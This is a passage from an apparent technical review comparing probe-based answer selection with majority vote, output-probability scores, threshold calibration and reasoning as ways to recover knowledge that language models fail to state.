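Output probabilities alone also provide evidence that models fail to write answers they could have given. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at the tokens a model ranks just below the one it chooses. For instance, a model asked for the capital of Washington state might write "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high score. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the $k$ most likely tokens.

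The table shows Hits@k for questions built from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Common entities are the most frequent tenth, and rare entities are the least frequent group.

| Model and entities | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, common | 48.3% | 61.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, rare | 36.9% | 49.5% | 76.6% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA3-70B, common | 57.8% | 67.9% | 86.7% | 92.1% |
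| Qwen2-1.5B, common | 23.3% | 32.9% | 59.8% | 75.3% |

By comparison, LLaMA3-8B's greedy answers were correct on only 9.8% of the questions about common entities. The paper's introduction gives a Hits@5 of 57.9% for this model, but the highest value in the detailed results is 48.3%. The 57.9% figure nearly matches the 70B model's.

These percentages overstate how often the model comes close to producing the correct answer. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the gold answer, so "Johnson" would match "John Lennon". With a hundred tokens to check, many matches will be accidental. Qwen2-1.5B reaches 75.3% at $k = 100$, but its greedy answers were correct on only 1.2% of the same questions. Comparing each list of tokens with the gold answer to a different question would show how many matches are accidental, but Tao and colleagues report no such baseline.

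Hits@k also measures something different from the insertion test. It looks at single tokens, while the probe scores whole answers, and a model can rank the right first token highly and then complete the wrong name. A highly ranked token can also have a low probability. If the top-ranked token has a probability of 0.99, the second can have at most 0.01. Because Hits@k uses only the output, a high value means that the output still contains some information about the answer. In the insertion test, the answer has almost no probability in the output, and the probe distinguishes it using the hidden state.

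A second experiment better indicates how much is recoverable. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer. Tao and colleagues removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, added the most likely remaining token to the prompt, and let the model continue. On common DBpedia entities, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6%, still far below its Hits@5 of 48.3%. LLaMA3-70B gained the most, rising from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%.

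A similar effect may have played a small part in *Inside-Out*. The prompt for Llama and Mistral included instructions to try their best but to output "None" if they could not answer. Gemma's prompt did not include the "None" option. Each "None" used up one of the 1,000 draws, so a model that gave this reply half the time would have made only 500 attempts to answer.

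## Choosing among sampled answers by probe score

This method samples $N$ answers from the model, scores each with a probe and returns the one with the highest score. It can help only when at least one sample is correct. On many questions the model writes the correct answer a few times and a wrong one more often, and a probe might pick out the correct one. Orgad and colleagues reported gains of 30 to 40 points on some kinds of question. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found that this method did about as well as returning the most frequent answer.

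### Rival ways to pick an answer

Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, and sampled 30 answers. Twenty-nine were "Caerleon" and one was the correct answer, "Blaenavon". The probe scored "Blaenavon" highest, so choosing by probe score gave the correct answer.

Majority vote returns the most frequent answer, here "Caerleon". Random choice draws one of the samples, so here it would be right one time in 30. Over a whole dataset, its accuracy is the average accuracy of a single sample. A program can also return the sample with the highest P(a|q). This often agrees with the vote, but P(a|q) covers one exact wording, while a vote can count several wordings of the same answer together. Greedy decoding uses no samples. The oracle is a hypothetical selector that returns a correct answer whenever the samples contain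 one, so its accuracy is the upper limit for every rule that picks from the samples.

Majority vote is the baseline to beat because it needs neither labels nor hidden states. If choosing by probe score beats greedy decoding but not majority vote, the gain may come from the extra samples rather than the probe.

### Gains by type of error

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question at a temperature of 1. They used questions from TriviaQA, Math (a set of arithmetic word problems), and Winobias, which asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that involve gender stereotypes about jobs. They used the probe they had trained to detect errors in greedy answers, and it read the last token of the answer itself.

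They also sorted the questions by how the 30 sampled answers were distributed. The table gives each rule's accuracy, in percent, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

| Type | What the samples look like | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At least half are refusals | 6 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| B1 | All correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B2 | At least half correct, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
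| C1 | At least half are the same wrong answer, none correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | At least half are the same wrong answer, some correct | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| D | A correct and a wrong answer about equally often | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| E1 | More than ten different answers, none correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | More than ten different answers, some correct | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

In their discussion, Orgad and colleagues say the large gains come from types C2, D and E1, but "E1" must be a slip for E2. Type E1 has no correct samples for the probe to choose, and the probe scored 0% on it in their detailed results. On E2, the probe scored 33 points higher than greedy decoding and 18 points higher than the vote.

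Some of the differences follow from the definitions of the types. In C2, one wrong answer makes up at least half the samples, so the vote has to fail, and any rule that sometimes picks a different answer will do better. In B2, the vote can hardly fail, and the probe scores 10 points lower than the vote.

Random choice is a fairer baseline within a type, and choosing by probe score beat it in both C2 (53% against 15%) and B2 (89% against 83%). Choosing the rarest answers would do well in C2 but worse than random in B2, and choosing the most common answers would do the opposite. The probe's scores therefore depended on something besides how often each answer appeared.

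The result for type A is less impressive. The vote scores zero there because it returns a refusal, and a program can skip refusals without reading hidden states. A vote among the remaining answers would be a stronger baseline.

Across all types combined, the gains on TriviaQA are much smaller. The next table shows the probe's lead over the majority vote in percentage points.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
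|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +4 | +13 | +2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2 | 0 | +7 |
| Mistral-7B | −3 | +11 | +21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | +8 | +18 |

The average lead is smallest, at less than one point, on TriviaQA, the only one of the three datasets that tests recalled facts. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe's 62% was lower than both the vote's 65% and greedy decoding's 63%. A 40-point gain on one type of question shrinks to a few points overall because many questions belong to types where choosing among the samples can help little or not at all.

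### A tenth of the available room

Gekhman and colleagues ran the same kind of test in *Inside-Out*, with 1,000 samples per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
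| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Gekhman and colleagues describe the probe's result as a 12% relative improvement over greedy decoding, which is 2.5 percentage points. As a share of the room between greedy decoding and the oracle, that is

$$\frac{23.7 - 21.2}{44.3 - 21.2} \approx 0.11$$

or about a tenth. The share is 15% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and only 4% for Gemma. The row with the gold answer added is not a usable method, since it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy the probe loses because some correct answers never appear among the samples.

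The oracle overstates how much a selector could realistically gain. With 1,000 samples, a model that guesses among hundreds of names will sometimes hit the right one, and the oracle counts that question as correct. Gekhman and colleagues mention guessing as a possible reason why the probe misses so many of the correct answers the model sampled. Fewer samples would lower the oracle's accuracy, so the same probe might recover a larger share of the possible gain.

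The share of the possible improvement that the probe recovers also depends on the baseline. Single samples at a temperature of 1 are much less accurate than greedy answers, and the probe recovers a third of the possible improvement over a randomly chosen sample, compared with a tenth over the greedy answer. But majority vote recovers 28% of the possible improvement over a random sample.

The probe's 1.4-point lead over P(a|q), the best of the other practical rules, amounts to about 75 of the 5,188 questions across the three models. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether each rule differed significantly from greedy decoding, but the table includes no such test of the probe's lead over P(a|q) or the vote. The table also omits P(True), which was their best external score in all twelve settings. Choosing the sample with the highest P(True) might have narrowed the lead further.

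The reply "None" may also contribute to the probe's advantage. The prompt for Llama and Mistral allowed this reply, but the prompt for Gemma did not. If "None" is the most frequent or most probable reply, the vote or P(a|q) selects it and gets the question wrong, while a probe can easily learn to reject it. The probe beat P(a|q) by 1.8 points in Llama and 2.0 in Mistral, but by only 0.5 in Gemma. Other differences between the models could explain this pattern. A simple way to check would be to remove "None" from the sampled answers before choosing among them.

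Gemma's small gain is surprising at first, because Gemma had the largest relative gap in K, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly. But a selector has to put a correct answer above every wrong one, which is much harder than ranking most pairs correctly. Suppose a correct answer has a 98% chance of outscoring each wrong answer, independently. Against 5 wrong answers, it comes first with probability

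$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

but against 220 wrong answers, the probability is only about 0.01. Real scores are not independent, so the drop would be less extreme, but it goes in the same direction. Gemma's samples suit a selector especially badly. They contain a correct answer for more questions than the other models' samples do, yet a single sample is correct less often, so Gemma's correct answers tend to be rarer among the wrong ones.

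### Near ties with the vote in reasoning models

Xi and colleagues tested two open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They sampled 32 answers to each of 1,000 questions from four datasets. NQ-open contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that models find very hard. The one-sample column comes from a separate set of ten samples per question. All figures are percentages.

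| Model | Dataset | One sample | Majority | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 44.0 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
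| Ministral-3-8B | NQ-open | 37.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 63.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | SimpleQA | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

On average, the probe scored half a point lower than the vote. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, since 0.7 points on TriviaQA is seven questions. The exception is Qwen on NQ-open, where the vote answered 34 more questions correctly. If anything, the comparison favours the probe, because Xi and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if their text matched after simple clean-up, so paraphrases split the vote.

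More samples did not help the probe much. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's accuracy was 77.8% with both 16 and 32 samples, while the oracle's rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. An extra sample may be the first correct one or a wrong answer with an unusually high probe score. The choice of layer also made little difference. The probe's accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 of Qwen's layers.

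### Ranking answers to the same question

This probe looks excellent by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.948 over all of Qwen's TriviaQA samples. To see why such a probe chooses no better than a vote, Xi and colleagues computed a within-question AUROC, which compares a correct sample only with wrong samples for the same question. The table gives the results for Qwen, and its last column shows the result of ranking each sample by how often its answer appeared.

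| Dataset | Questions with both correct and wrong samples | Probe, all samples | Probe, within questions | Answer frequency, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC drops from 0.948 to 0.743 when measured within questions. The within-question AUROC pooled over all four datasets is 0.650, but comparing this with TriviaQA's 0.948 would exaggerate the drop because the other three datasets lower the pooled figure.

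In the earlier example of an easy and a hard question with ten sampled answers each, suppose the nine correct answers to the easy question score 0.90 and the wrong one scores 0.95. On the hard question, the one correct answer scores 0.05 and the nine wrong ones score 0.10. The twenty answers form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, all of them pairing a correct answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one, so its AUROC is 0.81. But the top-scoring answer to each question is wrong, so choosing by probe score gets neither question right, while choosing at random would get one right on average.

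If the 0.95 is lowered to 0.85 and the 0.05 is raised to 0.15, the AUROC goes from 0.81 to 0.99, and the probe gets both choices right instead of neither. How well a probe selects answers can therefore change a lot while its overall AUROC changes only modestly.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measures these two abilities separately. Its within-question AUROC averages over questions that have both correct and wrong samples, and its cross-question index measures how well a score orders questions by the model's accuracy on them. Only the within-question AUROC is relevant to choosing an answer, while the cross-question index matters for warning a user that an answer is probably wrong.

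Answer frequency ranks samples about as well as the probe does, which fits the near tie between the probe and the vote. Yu and colleagues propose that correctness probes mostly track an answer's total probability, which may explain the similarity. With enough samples, a majority vote also finds the answer with the highest total probability, so the probe and the vote would tend to choose the same one. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that they do, because they could be right on different questions. Counting how often they pick the same answer would test this.

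The probe in Xi and colleagues' study also missed errors that the model made consistently. In a separate experiment, they gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe gave that answer a score of 0.67. In the "Blaenavon" example, by contrast, Orgad and colleagues' probe selected the correct answer over a wrong one that the model had given 29 times. However, they picked that example to illustrate the probe's successes. In the base version of Mistral-7B, their probe found the correct answer on only 27% of the questions where one wrong answer dominated and a correct one also appeared.

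### Possible reasons for the different verdicts

The measurements on factual questions differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The probe closes 34% of the gap between single-sample and oracle accuracy in *Inside-Out*, and for Qwen it closes 33% on TriviaQA and 27% on EntityQuestions. It beats the vote by 1.7 points in *Inside-Out* and by 0.7 and 0.9 points in the two Qwen tests. Gekhman and colleagues emphasise the improvement over greedy decoding, while Xi and colleagues emphasise that the probe scores close to the vote and far below the oracle. There may still be a real difference between the results, since the probe beat the vote in all three *Inside-Out* models but lost to it in some of the others.

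The researchers trained their probes differently, which may well explain why their results differ. Gekhman and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question, to keep the probe from learning only whether the model can answer. Xi and colleagues used about one sample per question, and Orgad and colleagues used one greedy answer per question, neither of which guards against this. Only the probe trained on pairs beat the vote in every model, which fits this explanation. But the studies also differ in models, prompts and questions, and Gekhman and colleagues did not compare their training method with the usual one. Training both kinds of probe on the same model and using them to choose from the same samples would isolate the effect of the training method.

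The choice of training questions probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the kind of question it was trained on. Xi and colleagues used a probe trained on TriviaQA for all four datasets, and its within-question AUROC fell from 0.743 on TriviaQA to 0.587 on NQ-open, where the vote had its one clear win. The training questions can't be the whole explanation, because in Ministral the vote also beat the probe on TriviaQA itself.

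Token position alone is unlikely to explain the different conclusions. Orgad and colleagues read the answer's last token, while Xi and colleagues read the token just before the answer. In a model that reasons first, the text before that token will often name the answer already. Xi and colleagues also compared seven positions, including the answer's last token, and found that the one before the answer was always close to the best.

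The sampling settings could affect both the probe and the vote. Xi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which removes many rare answers, including some correct ones that only a probe could pick out. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times at a temperature of 1 who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names. The correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once. The most frequent, Barry Lancet, appeared only four times, so a vote would have chosen him on weak evidence. At lower temperatures, samples agree more often, so there are fewer such questions on which a probe could outperform the vote.

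The type of model also matters. On the same dataset and with the same number of samples, Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 4 points higher than the vote in Mistral-7B-Instruct but 3 points lower in the base version of Mistral-7B. Neither is a reasoning model. Xi and colleagues tested selection only on reasoning models, so their results can't show whether reasoning itself removes the probe's advantage.

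### A selector that reads no hidden states

Besides majority vote, a selector based on surface features of the answers is another simple alternative to a probe. Kirin sampled four answers from a 2.6-billion-parameter model to each question in a synthetic logic task, and trained a probe on the hidden states of the complete answers. On the 39 test questions with both correct and wrong samples, the probe chose a correct answer 34 times, against 23 expected from random choice. Another selector chose correctly 35 times using only the answer's length, a ratio of lengths, whether the answer contained a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit.

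The explanation is that in 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had no readable conclusion, often because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 groups, avoiding such answers was enough to guarantee a correct choice.

Kirin then sampled again until every question had four readable answers, without checking which were correct. This left 32 test questions with both correct and wrong answers. The probe chose a correct answer on 27 of them and the surface-feature selector on 24, while random choice would be correct on about 21. The probe may be better than the surface-feature selector, but a difference of three questions is too small to tell, and its 95% interval runs from −6 to +25 percentage points.

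Closed-book questions with one-name answers offer fewer surface cues than a logic task with long written answers, but their sampled answers can still contain refusals, stray explanations and misspelled names, which simple features would also detect. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Gekhman and colleagues report results for choosing answers by surface features on their factual questions, so some of the probe's small lead there could come from rejecting badly formed answers.

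### Filtering and weighting

A probe can also improve accuracy by filtering out some answers, without having to find the single best one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on short true and false statements and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, with 20 samples per question. Of all samples, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the samples, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct.

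This gain of almost 9 points is larger than most of the selection gains, but it comes from discarding samples rather than choosing the best answer to each question. The filter kept about 93% of the correct samples and removed about 35% of the wrong ones. It could have achieved much of this by rejecting every sample for the hardest questions, which would leave those questions unanswered. A score can therefore work well as a filter even if it can't distinguish between answers to the same question.

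Even for filtering, a probe may be unnecessary when several finished samples are available. Kirin tested whether a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning could help decide which answers to withhold. The probe added no measurable benefit to a baseline that used each answer's length and confidence, features of the question, and how many of the other samples agreed. It did pick up more than agreement, since it still separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69 when all the other readable samples agreed. That may help in deciding whether to trust an answer, but not in choosing among samples that all give the same one.

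A gentler option is to weight each answer's vote by its score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) studies this method and finds that confidence scores distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one more reliably when the gap between their scores is larger. A weighted vote uses this because small differences in score barely change the totals, while large ones can overturn a narrow majority.

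Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to output the probe's scores as its own confidence, then weighted votes among its sampled answers by that confidence. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, the weighted vote was 79.1% accurate, compared with 78.6% for a plain vote and 77.8% for choosing the most confident answer. The weighted vote clearly beat choosing the most confident answer, but its lead over the plain vote was only 0.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 1.0).

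## Better prompts, thresholds and decoding as baselines

The gap between probe and model accuracy depends on which output-based baseline the probe is compared with. Most of the comparisons so far used a greedy answer, P(a|q) or P(True). Researchers can improve these baselines without reading hidden states, and each improvement removes one possible cause of the gap.

| Output score | What it corrects |
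|---|---|
| Greedy answer | nothing |
| P(a\|q) | token-by-token choices that miss a more probable answer |
| Length-normalised P(a\|q) | the penalty on long answers |
| P(a\|q) divided by the answer's usual probability | the penalty on rare wordings |
| P(True) | having to produce an answer instead of recognising it |
| Yes–no margin with a fitted threshold | a lean towards one reply |
| Worked examples in the prompt | an unfamiliar task format, and often the same lean |
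| Reasoning before the answer | too little computation before the answer begins |

### Length and wording

Choosing answers by P(a|q) instead of greedy decoding gained only 1.1 points in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues included P(a|q) mainly as a control, because a probe could beat greedy decoding just by finding the most probable complete answer.

Correcting for length can change accuracy much more, in either direction. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, scored multiple-choice options with the largest GPT-3 model without showing it the list of options. Averaging the log probability over an option's tokens raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text. On the easier ARC science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%.

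Their main concern was that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also right but isn't one of the options. Probabilities add up to one, so this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and a wrong option such as "Puddle" can win. Similarly, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

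Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the answer's usual probability:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

The generic prompt is a short string such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability after both the question and the generic prompt, so dividing the first probability by the second largely cancels the effect of its rarity. With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on the science benchmark OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%. A study that compared a probe only with plain P(a|q) on that benchmark could have counted those 25 points as hidden knowledge. But the same correction lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions by 10 points.

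It is less clear that competition between wordings causes the low scores. To remove this competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, so that the model scored the same text after two different contexts. They conclude that competition is the main problem, but reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability in only four of eight model sizes and lowered it in the two largest. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

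Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition cannot matter. If the listed options have a total probability of $M$, other wordings can share at most $1 - M$. They can't change the model's choice if

$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{runner-up})$$

For models trained to follow instructions, listing the options and adding two worked examples ruled out any effect on at least 95% of questions. But listing the options substantially lowered the accuracy of two models trained only to predict the next token. Dividing by the usual probability tended to hurt the models that benefited from seeing the options. No single output score is best for every model, so a probe study that reports only one may have picked a weak baseline.

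Competition between different wordings of "Volvo" didn't cause Gemma's error on the Volvo B58 question. "BMW" alone has a probability of 0.761, so it would still be the most probable answer even if every other answer were a wording of "Volvo".

Competition between wordings does affect K on that question, because K ranks each wording separately. "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. If these two correct wordings were each scored by their combined probability, K for P(a|q) would rise from 3/8 to 6/8, above the 5/8 of P(True). Also combining "BMW" with "BMW Group" would lower it to 4/8. *Inside-Out* reports no score that pools wordings, so the size of the effect across the full set of questions is unknown.

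### P(True) without examples

P(True) avoids competition between wordings because the model always chooses between the same two replies. It was the best external score in *Inside-Out*, but the version that the probe beat was fairly basic. Its prompt has no worked examples and tells the model to return only a letter, which leaves no room for reasoning. By contrast, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) follows Kadavath and colleagues in giving the model six worked examples before computing P(True).

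### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues applied most of these steps to one gap. They took 600 short proofs, built from 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas, and paired each true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. On this logic task, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that the researchers made with fixed rules, and reordering the options in the prompt made no difference.

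When the only allowed replies are YES and NO, the model answers YES if the margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit) is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and no conclusion had a margin below zero. True conclusions still usually had larger margins than false ones, so the margin had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

The fix is to answer YES only when the margin exceeds a fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy without any labels, but this works only because half the conclusions are known to be true.

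A simple model shows why the probe stays ahead. Suppose the scores of true and false conclusions follow bell curves of equal width. With equal numbers of each, the highest accuracy any threshold can reach is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.887 gives 80.4%, and 0.964 gives 89.8%. These are very close to the measured 81.0% and 89.8%. So the threshold accounts for 31 points of the probe's original 40-point lead, and better ranking accounts for the other 9.

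In larger models, the probe has much less of an advantage. The leads in the last row come from unrounded figures.

| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
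| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model scores 94.3% with no fitted threshold when it can answer only YES or NO. Villuri and colleagues attribute its improvement from 84.8% to 94.2% to calibration, but the table suggests that the lower score arose because some of its free answers contained neither word.

The probe's small remaining lead in the larger models is still useful on hard cases. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time.

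Worked examples also helped mainly by stopping Qwen3-0.6B from always answering YES, rather than by teaching it how to do the task. With four examples in the prompt, its average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

When Qwen3-0.6B could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margin could achieve. The probe, which used hidden states from before any reasoning, scored 89.8%. For this model, an ordinary change to how it generated answers was enough to close the whole accuracy gap.

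The threshold also depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the reply labels and the order of options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on phrasings with a very different offset, so researchers would need to refit it for each prompt.

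Preference training, which rewards answers that people like, doesn't seem to explain why a model always says yes. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before that training, and the 4B model had almost none.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance. They compare how well the output margin and a probe rank the same items.

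| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | reading the hidden states |
| Absent | ranks poorly | no better | neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are mainly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part. "Absent" means only that a linear probe detected no extra information in the hidden states tested.

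In a second task, which used mazes, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the model can't judge it from the position alone. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to the chance level of 0.5, so neither method could recover much.

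On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This lead of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, and a new threshold would do little to close it. By the bell-curve formula, the margin could give about 56% accuracy and the probe about 65%. The short mazes are therefore closer to concealment than to miscalibration, so it is harder to generalise from the logic result even within this study.

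### Recovering answers from collapsed scores

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) found a similar failure with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. Their questions also test reasoning from premises in the prompt. They scored each answer by the log probability of its full text, including a closing tag. Under this score, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 synthetic logic questions and got a third of the questions right.

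They added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false". They picked the constants so that the model would choose each answer equally often on a separate set of unlabelled questions. For one question whose correct answer was "true", the correction worked like this:

| Answer | Original score | Constant | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
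| false | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%, and 25 unlabelled questions were enough to reach 58.0% on average. Balancing the answers alone cannot explain the gain, because randomly shuffling the corrected answers among the questions would leave accuracy near a third. Length normalisation didn't help, and the model still chose "unknown" 99.9% of the time.

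Scoring only the first token of each answer gave most of this improvement without any fitting, reaching 56.8% accuracy. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from adding up probabilities over the rest of the text. In the 2B model, however, first-token scoring left accuracy at 33.3%, and the fitted constants raised it only to 38.1%.

A probe on the 9B model scored 83.0% on the same questions, so the constants closed a little over half of the gap. In Qwen3-0.6B, the fitted threshold had closed about 78% of the gap. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from distortions that vary between questions, including competition between wordings, so a constant cannot remove them.

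The correction also doesn't work for every model. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of written logic problems, it raised accuracy from 36.2% to 56.6% for OLMo-2-1B and from 33.3% to 47.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but left Pythia-12B at chance. The correction needs a good estimate of how often each answer is correct, which is easy to get on a balanced benchmark but harder in ordinary use.

### How much of this applies to entity facts

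These experiments used logic problems and mazes, many of them synthetic, and the prompt always contained all the information needed to answer. Questions about spouses or record labels require recall, so the results may not apply to them.

A threshold offset also doesn't change how answers are ranked, so it can't explain the probe's lead over P(True) in *Inside-Out*. Threshold offsets are much more relevant to studies that compare a probe's accuracy with the model's yes–no accuracy.

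An offset that differs between answers could change their ranking. If a model tends to accept famous names, "BMW Group" gets a larger boost than "Volvo Buses", which lowers K. Dividing P(a|q) by the answer's usual probability is meant to remove such an offset. A similar correction for P(True) could subtract the average score a name gets when offered as the answer to unrelated questions. *Inside-Out* tests neither correction. The choice of reference questions would matter, because accuracy reached only 55.9% when Villuri and colleagues estimated their threshold from prompts with placeholder text.

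The letters in the P(True) prompt are another possible source of error. Villuri and colleagues found that replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters could reverse a larger model's ranking. With one order of options, the 4B model's AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Nothing that extreme happened in *Inside-Out*, where P(True) beat the other output scores. But a model that doesn't reliably match each letter to its meaning would rank answers less well, and no threshold could fix that. Averaging over both letter assignments, or using "yes" and "no", would test for this with little extra compute.

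### Reasoning before a factual answer

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped all three models they tested answer questions like "Who is the author of [X]?", even though such questions have no steps to work through. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain seems to come from better recall.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 20.6% with reasoning turned off and 26.2% with its reasoning replaced by repeated filler text. The gain was similar on entity questions. Filler never fully matched real reasoning. Writing the filler phrase only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

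The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". When given its own list of the other kings, it correctly answered Birendra.

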